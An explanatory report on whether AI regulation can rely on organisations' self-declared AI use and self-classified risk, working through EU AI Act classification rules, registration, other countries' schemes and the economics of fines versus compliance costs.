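# Can AI oversight rely on self-declared AI use and self-classified risk?

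## Two declarations that AI oversight depends on

AI oversight is the work public bodies do to keep the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within the law. Much of it relies on the organisations under oversight to declare whether they use AI and whether each use is high-risk. These two declarations determine which duties apply to a system, and often whether any official looks at it.

An organisation makes a self-declaration when it states whether it uses AI in some activity and nobody checks the statement at the time. It self-classifies when it decides which legal risk category its own system falls into. Officials collect both in a register, an official list of AI systems that some governments call an inventory. Verification means checking a declaration against evidence that the organisation does not fully control, and it happens later, if at all.

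Suppose a software firm sells a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. The software firm is the provider, meaning the company that develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets or uses it under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. If the chain commissioned a ranking program and used it under its own name, it would be both.

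A high-risk system is one that a law places under heavier duties because of what people use it for. Much the same technique can rank job applicants or sort invoices, but only the ranking can keep someone out of a job. Each law draws the line in a different place. EU law relies heavily on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines that purpose by what the provider says in its own instructions, sales material and technical documents. Classification therefore starts from a description the provider writes.

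### Why regulators ask instead of looking

Regulators mostly cannot see inside organisations. A firm is often the best source on its products' risks and its own behaviour, as *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) argued about regulation in general, long before AI rules existed. Officials are badly placed to gather this information themselves, or at least to do so cheaply. Firms readily share what flatters them, but regulators also need information that firms would rather withhold. The article opens with a line from a 1950 US Supreme Court case about getting information from people who are best able to give it and "most interested in not doing so".

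How much outsiders can learn about an AI system varies a lot. When a product is on open sale, they can learn about it without the company's cooperation, because users complain, researchers test it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts such products with systems that a developer uses only internally, which produce none of those signals. The supermarket's ranking program is somewhere between the two, since applicants see a rejection letter but may not learn from it that software ranked them.

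There are also too many AI systems for any inspectorate to visit them all. In the US federal government, 41 agencies list 3,611, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the reporting, considers it impracticable to ask for a separate entry for every piece of off-the-shelf AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report twenty everyday uses collectively, including transcribing meetings, sorting email and unlocking a phone by face recognition, unless a particular use is what OMB calls high-impact.

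Even an inspector who found a system would have to learn from its users what it was for, because the same product can carry different risks. One office may use a general chatbot to draft a newsletter while the office next door uses it to shortlist candidates.

### From a system to the register

A high-risk system reaches the register only if five things happen in order.

1. Someone in a position to report the system knows that it exists. A department may have bought it without telling head office, a vendor may have added it to software already in place, or a contractor may run it.
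2. That person recognises it as AI. Staff may know the ranking program only as "the scoring tool". OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), which the 2025 guidance replaced, told agencies that no system was too simple to count. The 2025 version covers AI inside other software and AI from third parties, and tells agencies in doubt to lean towards including a system.
3. Someone states what the system is for. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness guide for organisations outside the EU, warns that a product name or a vendor's description will not do. The organisation has to consider the intended purpose, the actual use, the people affected and any changes made to the system.
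4. Someone compares that purpose with the legal categories and picks one.
5. Someone sends in the entry. The same guide recommends a named owner for every significant system, which helps here, since a report that is everyone's job easily becomes nobody's.

An organization has to declare its AI use accurately before it can classify the risk correctly. A compliance officer cannot classify a program they don't know about, and even a careful legal analysis leads to a confident but wrong classification if it starts from the wrong purpose.

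### Four kinds of failure

The register can be wrong in two ways. In non-declaration, a system that should be in the register is missing. In under-classification, the organisation has put a system in a lower risk category than the rules require. Either can happen innocently or knowingly, and the remedy depends on whether the organisation knew.

An entry may be missing innocently, because the organisation does not know about the duty or does not know about the system. Guidance works well on ignorance of the duty, which can be widespread. *Reducing the Risk of Policy Failure* (Parker, 2000), a report for the OECD, described Norwegian workplace-safety rules that took effect in 1992. Two years later, 43% of managers in small and medium-sized firms had never heard of the rules, compared with 6% in large firms. Fines would have been a slower way to inform those managers than guidance. Ignorance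 of the system is harder to fix with written information alone, because organisations also need to know how to search, for example by asking their purchasing department, vendors and contractors.

Honest error happens when people know the system and the rules and still get the answer wrong. They may decide that a tool is not AI, or place it in the wrong category. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, for on-the-job training. The agent would be high-risk if the company counted as an "educational or vocational training institution", and two careful lawyers could file different answers about whether it does. The remedy is a clearer rule, which need not be longer. Parker cites a comparison in which inspectors rated nursing homes more reliably against 31 broad Australian standards than against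 more than 500 US federal ones.

In deliberate under-classification, the software firm knows that its program ranks applicants but describes it as a "productivity aid for recruiters". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that this choice can serve the firm's interest, because a lower category means fewer duties. Better guidance will not help and may even show the firm where the line between categories is. Penalties can help if the firm thinks somebody might catch it, but they also do harm if officials impose them without regard to the cause of the misclassification. Parker collected studies in which strict, coercive inspection wore down the goodwill of people who had been willing to comply.

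Some entries are missing because an organisation knows that it should report a system but stays silent. It may have something to hide, or it may find the form too much trouble. A penalty for false statements does not apply, because the organisation has made no statement. A more suitable remedy is detection from outside, using evidence that the organisation does not control, such as a vendor's customer list or a complaint from an employee. Silence can also leave a regulator unable to demand the missing information. *Internal Deployment Gaps* describes rules under which officials need to know about a system's capabilities and use before they have the authority to ask about them.

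(Parker's own scheme has three conditions for compliance: people must know and understand the rule, be willing to follow it and be able to. The last of these is easy to forget. A deployer whose vendor refuses to explain the product may be informed, willing and stuck.)

The four are hard to tell apart from outside. According to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026), New York's state inventory leaves out the Office of Children and Family Services, although that office had publicised its subcontractor's use of AI software to monitor and train caseworkers. The use was no secret, but the inventory would have the same gap whether the person responsible for answering did not know of it, believed that a contractor's software did not count, or did not reply.

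Tax officials face this problem too, and each year they try to estimate how much each cause contributes. In June 2026 HMRC, the UK tax authority, attributed 35% of the gap between tax owed and tax paid to carelessness, 16% to error and 12% to evasion. A policy aimed only at deliberate cheating would have missed most of that money. The split is partly a matter of judgement. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025), the previous year's edition, calls its breakdown illustrative and bases it on management information, assumptions and expert opinion as well as past data. AI regulators can't expect a more precise breakdown until they investigate individual cases.

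### How modest losses add up

In this illustrative example with invented percentages, a group of organisations runs 100 high-risk systems. Their head offices are aware of 80% of them. Staff recognise 80% of those as AI, and classify 75% of the recognised ones correctly. No errors occur in stating purposes or submitting entries.

| Step | Share that passes | Systems left |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in use | | 100 |
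| Head office knows of the system | 80% | 80 |
| Staff recognise it as AI | 80% | 64 |
| Staff classify it correctly | 75% | 48 |

Only 48 of the 100 systems are registered as high-risk, although each step has a respectable success rate on its own. Of the 52 missing, head office did not know about 20, staff did not recognize 16 as AI, and 16 were put in too low a risk category. An auditor who rechecked every classification decision could recover the last 16 but not the other 36, because those were never classified.

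Perfecting a single step has a limited effect. If staff classified every system correctly and the other rates stayed the same, 64 of the 100 systems would get through. If head office instead knew of every system, 60 would. For 90 to get through, each of the three steps would have to work about 97% of the time.

The multiplication is exact only because each percentage is a share of the systems that passed the previous step. Someone who measured each of the three rates across all 100 systems could not just multiply them. The number of systems that get through could be anywhere from 35, if the failures all fell on different systems, to 75, if they fell on the same obscure ones.

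Epidemiologists call this arithmetic the surveillance pyramid. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) give an example in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care and the notification system captures 55% of those. About 30 in every 100 infections reach the official figures. They distinguish people who never saw a doctor from patients who saw one but were not reported, much as an organisation that doesn't know about an AI system differs from one that knows but doesn't declare it. They also show how to correct the count, in this case by multiplying the reported cases by about 3.4. That factor typically comes from studies that look for infections directly in the community. In the AI example the factor would be about 2.1, but we can calculate it only because the example assumed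 a total of 100 systems. An official who had only the 48 entries could not work out the total from them.

### What an empty register can mean

The difficulty is greatest when the count is zero. An empty register may mean that the organisation has no risky systems, or that it has some and reported none. *Chapter 18* of a manual from the CDC, the main US public health agency, raises the same problem about disease reports: "How can you tell if zero means zero?"

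An empty return is weak evidence that an organisation has no high-risk systems. An official might think a small organisation is equally likely to run one such system or none. If any such system has the 48% chance from the example of reaching the register, an empty return lowers the probability that the organisation has one from 50% to about 34% (0.52 divided by 1.52). If an organisation had ten systems and their chances of being missed were independent, all ten would be missed about once in 700 times. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one person's narrow reading of a definition can remove all ten at once. When many bodies all report zero, as CalMatters reported that nearly 200 Californian state entities did, a real absence or a common cause is therefore much more likely than a series of unrelated omissions.

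Polio campaigners in Latin America found a good way to tell whether a country that reported no polio was free of it or was missing cases. They counted every case of sudden limp paralysis in children under 15, whatever the cause, because conditions other than polio produce such cases at a steady rate. If a country found at least one case per 100,000 children, investigated the cases properly and saw no polio, it could be fairly confident that it had none. If it found fewer, it had perhaps stopped looking. Nobody knows a comparable background rate for high-risk AI, and the CDC acknowledges that few other diseases have one.

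The manual's other methods carry over to AI more easily. One is to count the suspected cases that investigators ruled out. The AI equivalent would be a list of the systems that the organisation judged not to be high-risk, with its reasons. Such a list shows that someone checked, and it lets outsiders dispute the organisation's judgments.

Another approach is to require an explicit report of zero. OMB requires federal agencies that use no AI to notify it and post a public notice. The polio campaign asked clinics for a weekly report even when they had no cases, but an evaluation in one country suggested that local staff were reporting zero without searching for patients. A signed statement of "none" makes someone responsible for the answer, but it does not show that anyone looked. The rest of the return may be more informative. An agency that declared no AI at all, not even the email sorting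 and meeting transcripts on OMB's list of everyday uses, probably did not search.

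## How the law leaves classification to the provider or user

In the EU, the provider of an AI system usually decides which legal risk category it belongs to. Article 6 of the AI Act sets out how to classify the system, and no official has to approve the result before the system goes on sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe classification as the provider's responsibility. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products once they are on the EU market, supervise it.

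A provider applying Article 6 has five questions to answer:

1. Is the system AI at all?
2. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under Annex I of the Act?
3. Is its intended purpose one of the uses listed in Annex III?
4. If so, does one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) apply?
5. Does the system profile people? If it does, the exceptions are unavailable.

The software firm from the earlier example, which sells a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, can work through them in order.

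### Is it AI, and is it a safety component?

Under the Act's definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The firm's program qualifies because it infers from CVs how to rank applicants. A program that only rejected applicants without a forklift licence, using a rule typed in by a recruiter, probably would not qualify, because the Act's preamble excludes software that merely executes rules written entirely by people. The firm could then stop at this question, even though the program would still reject applicants.

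Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk on this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The CV program is neither, so the firm moves on to the next route.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and changes the definition of a safety component. A component now counts as one if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. It fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. According to recital 7 in the preamble, the provider determines that purpose.

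Three new paragraphs in Article 6 mark out the limits:

- Article 6(1a) excludes systems whose only use is in non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion. If a system's failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, the system is a safety component.
- Article 6(1c) deals with products that need a third-party assessment solely because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health and safety. Those products do not meet the condition for high-risk status.

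If a gas boiler uses AI to reduce its fuel consumption, the manufacturer can call this performance optimisation and rely on Article 6(1a). But if a malfunction could fill the kitchen with carbon monoxide, Article 6(1b) makes the AI a safety component whatever the manufacturer calls it. An inspector can test for this danger on a workbench. The rest of Article 6 depends much more on how the provider describes its product.

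### Is the use on the list?

Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, but only the specific uses it lists within each area count. One listed use is recruitment, including software to filter applications and evaluate candidates, so the firm's program is plainly covered. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page introducing the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI.

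Adding a human reviewer would not take the program off the high-risk list. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which cover the listed uses, only the intended purpose matters at this stage, and a recruiter who checks every ranking does not change what the program is for. Human oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status, so a provider cannot also use it to avoid that status.

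The classification can depend on who uses the program. If the firm sold much the same matching software to applicants to help them tailor their CVs to a vacancy, the software would fall outside the list, because the applicant would control it and the employer would never see its advice.

The firm could also rename the program a "document assistant" and forbid its use in hiring in the terms of service. The European Commission would not accept that exclusion if the firm's adverts or examples still promoted ranking applicants. Any limit on use has to be clear and consistent across the instructions, contracts, sales material and technical documents. If the firm instead presented the program as good for almost anything and did not consistently exclude hiring, the Commission would treat hiring as part of its intended purpose, particularly where that use was feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

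A provider might challenge that last step. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. On a strict reading, a use the provider never mentioned is not an intended one. The Commission would probably answer that a customer cannot misuse a general tool by doing something the provider has left open. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

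If the firm excludes hiring everywhere and the supermarket chain still uses the document assistant to rank applicants, responsibility for classifying the system passes to the supermarket. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider normally has to give the new one documents and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A consistent exclusion therefore spares the software firm both the provider's duties for the high-risk use and the duty to help the supermarket, which can be left responsible for a system whose workings it cannot examine.

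### Do any of the four exceptions apply?

A system with a listed use is still not high-risk if it meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), which lawyers call the filter:

- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or spotting duplicates.
- (b) It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing a drafted text.
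- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

A system needs to meet only one condition to qualify for an exception. The provider does not also have to show that the system is harmless, and the European Commission accepts that some risk may remain. But the Commission wants each condition read narrowly, because the exceptions weaken rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned businesses in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

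The ranking program meets none of the conditions. Scoring and ranking involve a value judgement, as does labelling a document "useful" or "less useful", so none of these is a narrow procedural task. Preparatory software may give a recruiter general information, but not a recommendation about a particular applicant. Conditions (b) and (c) both require a completed human assessment, and the ranking appears before the recruiter has made one.

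Suppose the firm removes the ranking. The program pulls degrees and job histories out of the CVs and puts them into a database that recruiters can search. The Commission gives almost exactly this as an example of an exempt system. It also gives an example of a high-risk system, in which a recruiter enters criteria such as years of experience and the software searches websites and CV databases to produce a shortlist.

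These two examples are similar, since a recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with five years' experience also gets a shorter list. The difference seems to be how much the software decides who is a good match. A search that returns every CV containing a certain phrase, in order of arrival, probably stays exempt. Once the software puts the "best matches" at the top, it is ranking people. Many search tools do this by default, so a routine update could change the program's legal category without the compliance department knowing.

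Splitting the program into parts would not help either. If one module extracts the CV data, another scores it and a third sorts the scores, the Commission would assess all three as one system. A module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed results that materially influence a decision about an individual.

### Does it profile people?

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list, even when it meets one of the four conditions. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement about them.

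The ranking program uses people's CVs to judge how well they would do a job, so it profiles them. It already met none of the exceptions, so profiling doesn't change its classification. Profiling matters more for a tool that would otherwise be exempt. For example, a program that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring can meet condition (c) if it works on anonymised records. If it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who did the interviews, it profiles them and loses the exemption.

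The table applies the draft guidelines to several versions of the CV tool. The result in the first row follows from the Act's definition of AI, and the other results follow from the Commission's reasoning or examples.

| Version of the tool | Deciding point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discards CVs by a fixed, human-written rule | Probably not AI | Outside the Act |
| Advises applicants on their own CVs | Not used in the employer's selection | Not a listed use |
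| Organises CV details in a searchable database | Limited task with no material influence | Exempt, with registration |
| Checks a professional licence against an official registry | Narrow procedural task | Exempt, with registration |
| Audits past hiring using anonymised records | Detects patterns in finished decisions | Exempt, with registration |
| Performs the same audit and evaluates individual recruiters | Profiling | High-risk |
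| Ranks applicants for a recruiter to review | Evaluates candidates | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants in adverts, while its terms forbid hiring use | Marketing outweighs the disclaimer | High-risk |

### What a provider that exempts itself must do

When a provider uses an exception, neither it nor its customers have to meet the duties for high-risk systems. The provider still has to document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the intended purpose, explain why the use is on the high-risk list, say which exception applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must give the document to a market surveillance authority on request.

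The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages deployers to look there before they buy. If the supermarket chain found that the software firm had registered its program as a CV organiser, but the salesperson was offering it as a ranking tool, the chain would have good reason to ask questions.

An authority that disagrees with the classification can require the provider to correct it, and can impose a penalty if the provider misclassified the system to get around the rules. The draft therefore distinguishes deliberate under-classification from honest error, at least for penalties.

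Registration has a large gap, however. These rules require documentation and registration only from a provider that accepts that its system has a listed use and then claims an exception. A provider that decides its product is not AI, or is not on the list, registers nothing. A firm could keep a CV database out of the register by calling it a general filing tool, even if another firm registers the same product as a recruitment tool. A firm that wants to avoid attention therefore has more reason to argue that its system is not on the list than to claim an exception.

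### How the registration duty survived

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempted systems. Providers would still have had to document their assessments and produce them on request. The Commission's main argument was that requiring public registration as well as a file would impose a disproportionate cost on providers whose systems pose no significant risk.

The weakness in that argument is that only the provider has judged the risk so far. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, two EU privacy bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, argued that removing registration would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim exemptions they were not entitled to. A file available on request is also of limited use if the authority does not know the system exists.

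The European Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register exempted systems. In recital 22 of the final regulation, they call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but want it to be simpler and more proportionate. They therefore deleted points 7 and 9 from section B of Annex VIII, which lists what the provider must enter for an exempted system.

Point 7 was a short summary of the provider's grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and point 9 was a list of the member states where the system is available. The entry must still identify the provider and the system, and give the system's intended purpose, its market status and the exception claimed.

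Losing point 7 matters more than losing the list of countries, because outsiders need the provider's reasons to dispute a classification. An authority can still get the full reasoning from the provider's file, but a rejected applicant, a journalist or a competitor can see only which exception the provider chose. Even that may mislead them. The Commission's own example of the CV database describes a "narrow procedural" task, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks, and a careful provider could easily copy that mistake into the register.

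### When the rules apply

The Commission was supposed to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026. It released a draft on 19 May (IAPP, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and the consultation on it ran until 23 July. A week after that, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described the classification guidelines as a draft, although the Commission had already adopted separate guidelines on transparency. The Commission's page has only the May draft. The Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* by the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

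The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) appeared seven weeks before the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the regulation with the new definition of safety components. The Commission will need to check what the draft says about these components against the final wording. Until it adopts a final text, providers have to plan around examples that could change. Secure Privacy nevertheless expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, and advises any provider that departs from them to keep a file explaining why.

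The European Union has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the first harmonised standard on high-risk AI came out only that month and that the rest were still under development. The classification test in Article 6 is also postponed, so a provider that classifies its CV program today is preparing for a duty that does not yet apply.

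Even then, the new rules will not apply to many systems already on the market. If the firm puts its ranking program on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once it significantly changes the design. A single sale before that date also covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private employer's software has no such deadline, and the provider will again be the first to judge whether an update changes the design significantly.

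### Three other designs

Canada, South Korea and Vietnam also rely on organisations to classify their own systems, but they ask for the judgement in different ways.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments, so the classifier is usually the user of the system. Before a department puts an automated decision system into operation, it has to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with about a hundred questions on matters such as the decision, the people affected, the data and the safeguards. The answers earn points, and the risk score, as a share of the maximum, determines the impact level:

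| Risk score | Impact level |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | I |
| 26–50% | II |
| 51–75% | III |
| 76–100% | IV |

Good safeguards can lower a system's level. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation gets a 15% deduction from its risk score. With that deduction, a system with a risk score of 54% would drop from Level III to Level II, which carries lighter duties.

The scoring replaces one broad legal judgement with many narrower ones. Departments must also publish the results, which lets outsiders challenge a particular answer. But the scoring cannot correct a false answer, and a department that scores just above a threshold can see which answers would bring it below.

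South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI in listed areas, including hiring. A company must review in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. This is a good remedy for honest error, because an unsure company can get an official view instead of paying for another legal opinion. In the EU, an unsure provider can put questions to a service desk or a market surveillance authority, but Article 6 of the AI Act has no comparable confirmation procedure.

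The Korean option does much less about deliberate under-classification, since a company that expects an unwelcome answer can choose not to ask the ministry. Requests may also come mostly from careful companies with borderline products, in which case the ministry would learn little from them about the companies that never asked.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, sets three risk levels: low, medium and high. The provider classifies its own system before use and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology if the result is medium or high. If it cannot determine the level, it can ask the ministry for guidance. A provider that wrongly classifies a high-risk system as medium must still send a notification, which an official can question, but a provider that classifies the same system as low does not have to notify the ministry.

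## What an organisation gains and risks by declaring less

In all of these systems, the organisation that chooses the category also pays to meet its requirements. If the software firm classifies its CV-ranking program as high-risk, it has to document the program, set up quality controls and keep both up to date. If it picks a lower category, it saves the cost of this work, but an authority may find out and fine it. Economists have a simple method for weighing such a saving against the risk of a fine, which they first developed to study tax evasion.

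### When under-declaring pays

Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, treated hiding income as a gamble. A taxpayer who hides some income pays no tax on it if nobody notices, and a penalty if somebody does. For an organisation with an AI system, under-declaring pays on average when

C > p × F

- C is the cost the organisation avoids by choosing the lower category.
- p is the probability of detection, meaning the chance that an authority both finds the false classification and makes its case.
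- F is the penalty.

If complying costs a firm €200,000 and the fine for under-declaring is €1 million, a 10% chance of detection makes the expected fine €100,000, so under-declaring is cheaper. At a 20% chance, the expected fine equals the cost of complying.

Many people pay their taxes in full, although this reasoning implies that almost everyone should cheat. *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo's later review of the theory, considers a penalty rate of twice the tax rate. A taxpayer then gains on average by evading whenever the chance of detection is below one half, and tax offices audit far fewer than one return in ten. Sandmo suggests that people pay because they overestimate the chance of detection, because employers report wages directly to the tax office, and because they fear disgrace or have a conscience. Managers can also overestimate the risk and have consciences, but usually nobody sends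 the regulator a separate report of a company's AI.

Classification also differs from tax because it is all or nothing. A cautious taxpayer can hide just €100, but a firm with one product can't under-classify a small part of it. A cautious firm will therefore want better than break-even odds before it under-classifies.

This calculation applies only to organisations that knowingly decide how much to declare. An organisation that is ignorant or mistaken isn't weighing C against anything, so a bigger fine won't change its answer unless it leads the organisation to check that answer.

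### What complying costs

The most quoted estimate of C comes from the European Commission's 2021 *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which put the first-year cost of one high-risk product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm with 50 employees. Little of that is spent on the product itself. The firm has to build a quality management system (written procedures for how it designs and checks its products) and employ someone to run it at €62,400 a year. A firm that already has such a system would pay €159,000 to €202,000.

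The evidence behind these figures is thin. They come from two interviews with a health software expert at Philips. The expert priced a medical device made by a 100-person company, and the researchers then scaled the costs down. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at a workshop thought the expert's figures were the most realistic.

Both ranges also include outside audits, which the final Act does not require for most of the listed uses, including hiring. Without the audits, the cost is about €156,000 to €231,000 for a firm with no quality system, and €99,000 to €114,000 for one that already has one.

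The number of firms without a quality system therefore matters, and people disagreed about it from the beginning. According to Khari Johnson's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), an article in WIRED, Commission staff left quality systems out of the official impact assessment because most AI companies already had them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included them and warned small businesses of costs of up to €400,000.

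CEPS, the Brussels think tank that carried out the Commission's study with two consultancies, called the €400,000 figure too high in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It guessed that the critics had added a year's upkeep to the set-up cost. But the study adds the same two costs for a 100-person company without a quality system, and arrives at a maximum of €401,450. The critics' figure was fair for the worst case at a company of that size, but misleading for a typical one.

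The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article arguing against the rules, gives higher figures. For a 50-person firm whose AI falls under the product safety laws in Annex I, it estimates initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year.

More firms may face these costs than the Commission expected. It thought 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified 142 of 559 German AI start-ups, or 25%, as high-risk. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the institute counted each start-up by its riskiest use and start-ups aren't typical of all AI.

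### What a fine can cost

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a provider that fails in its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the article's current wording.

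For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever amount is lower. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps, the next size up, for both fines.

Suppose the software firm has 50 employees and a turnover of €5 million. The maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be €150,000, which is less than the €216,000 at the bottom of the cost range. On this simple comparison, the firm would gain by under-declaring even if an authority were certain to catch it. Misleading the authority afterwards would add at most €50,000. The maximum fine reaches the low cost estimate only at a turnover of €7.2 million, and the high estimate at €10.6 million.

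A company with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of €30 million for the same violation. To make the comparison easier, the table uses the same compliance costs for this company as for the small firm, although they are unlikely to be exactly equal.

| | Turnover of €5 million | Turnover of €1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost avoided | €216,000–319,000 | €216,000–319,000 |
| Highest possible fine | €150,000 | €30 million |
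| Under-declaring pays if the chance of detection is below (simple sum) | Any chance, even 100% | 0.7–1.1% |
| The same, if a caught firm must then pay the full cost of complying | 59–68% | 0.7–1.1% |

The fines could deter a large company even if authorities rarely caught anyone, but might barely deter a small one. If the small company already had a quality system and needed no outside audits, its costs would fall below €150,000, and the fine would start to deter it even by the simple calculation.

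These are maximum fines, and an authority may impose much less. If it usually fined companies a tenth of the maximum, the large company would break even at a detection chance of about 7% to 11% instead of about 1%. The chance of detection depends on whether authorities can find undeclared AI.

The lower limit makes sense because a €15 million fine would bankrupt a firm with a turnover of €5 million and end production of anything useful it makes. As Sandmo recalls, Adam Smith complained in 1776 that penalties for tax evasion ruined people in this way. But the maximum fine can rise sharply when a company has too many employees to qualify for the lower limit. With a turnover of €100 million, a small mid-cap faces a fine of at most €3 million, while a company with too many employees faces up to €15 million.

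### What the simple sum leaves out

An authority that catches a firm can make it comply, so the firm loses what it saved by under-declaring. Being caught therefore costs C + F, and under-declaring pays when C > p × (C + F). The simple sum leaves out the lost savings, but the last row of the table includes them. The tax model does too, since Sandmo's penalty rate already includes the tax that the evader should have paid.

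A firm that declares less and is caught later has therefore postponed some of its costs and permanently avoided others. The small firm's €216,000 consists of about €145,000 for set-up and €71,400 for a year's upkeep. If an authority catches the firm after three years, it still has to pay for set-up, but it has saved about €214,000 in upkeep. Authorities can take avoided losses into account when they set a fine, but the fine cannot exceed €150,000.

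The firm may also lose business. An authority can restrict sales of a product that breaks the rules, and the supermarket chain that bought the program as a harmless CV organiser might cancel its contract. Rejected applicants might sue both companies. If these losses came to €500,000, the small firm's break-even chance would fall from 59–68% to about 25–33%. A firm this size probably has more to fear from customers finding out than from the regulator.

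High-risk status can delay a launch. The European Commission's study acknowledged that waiting for certification costs companies money but did not estimate how much. A start-up with six months of cash left may care more about the delay than about any audit fee.

### New York City's smaller penalties

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have the tool audited for bias and to tell applicants about it. Employers decide for themselves whether their software is such a tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. These sums are trivial to a large employer, and if it were penalised for only one violation, it would save money by skipping any audit that cost more than $500.

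However, each day of use without an audit is a separate violation. Suppose an audit costs $20,000, a figure invented for this example. At the highest penalty rates, an employer without an audit would owe that much after 14 days and more than half a million dollars after a year. Deterrence depends much more on whether the city counts each day than on the size of each penalty. An employer that has never seen the city count days will probably expect to pay only $500.

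### Why a lower penalty can bring firms forward

Authorities can also penalise organisations less for being honest. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extended the model of deterrence to include the option of confessing.

If the fine is €1 million and the chance of detection is 5%, a firm that has broken the rules will pay €50,000 on average. It will keep quiet if confessing also costs €1 million, but it does slightly better by confessing if that costs €49,000. The lower penalty barely weakens the deterrent, because breaking the rules still costs about €50,000 on average. Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages. The authority saves the money it would spend looking for people who report themselves, and those people swap a large, uncertain loss for a smaller, certain one.

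The reduction in penalty for confessing can be too large. If confessing carried no penalty, a firm could break the rules for as long as it liked and confess when an inspection seemed likely.

A firm that confesses to misclassifying its AI also has to start complying. At a 5% chance of detection, the large company in the table expects silence to cost about €1.5 million. Coming forward would cost it €216,000 plus any fine, so it would accept a reduced fine of up to about €1.3 million. The small firm expects silence to cost only about €18,000, which is less than the cost of complying, so it would not come forward even if the authority waived the fine.

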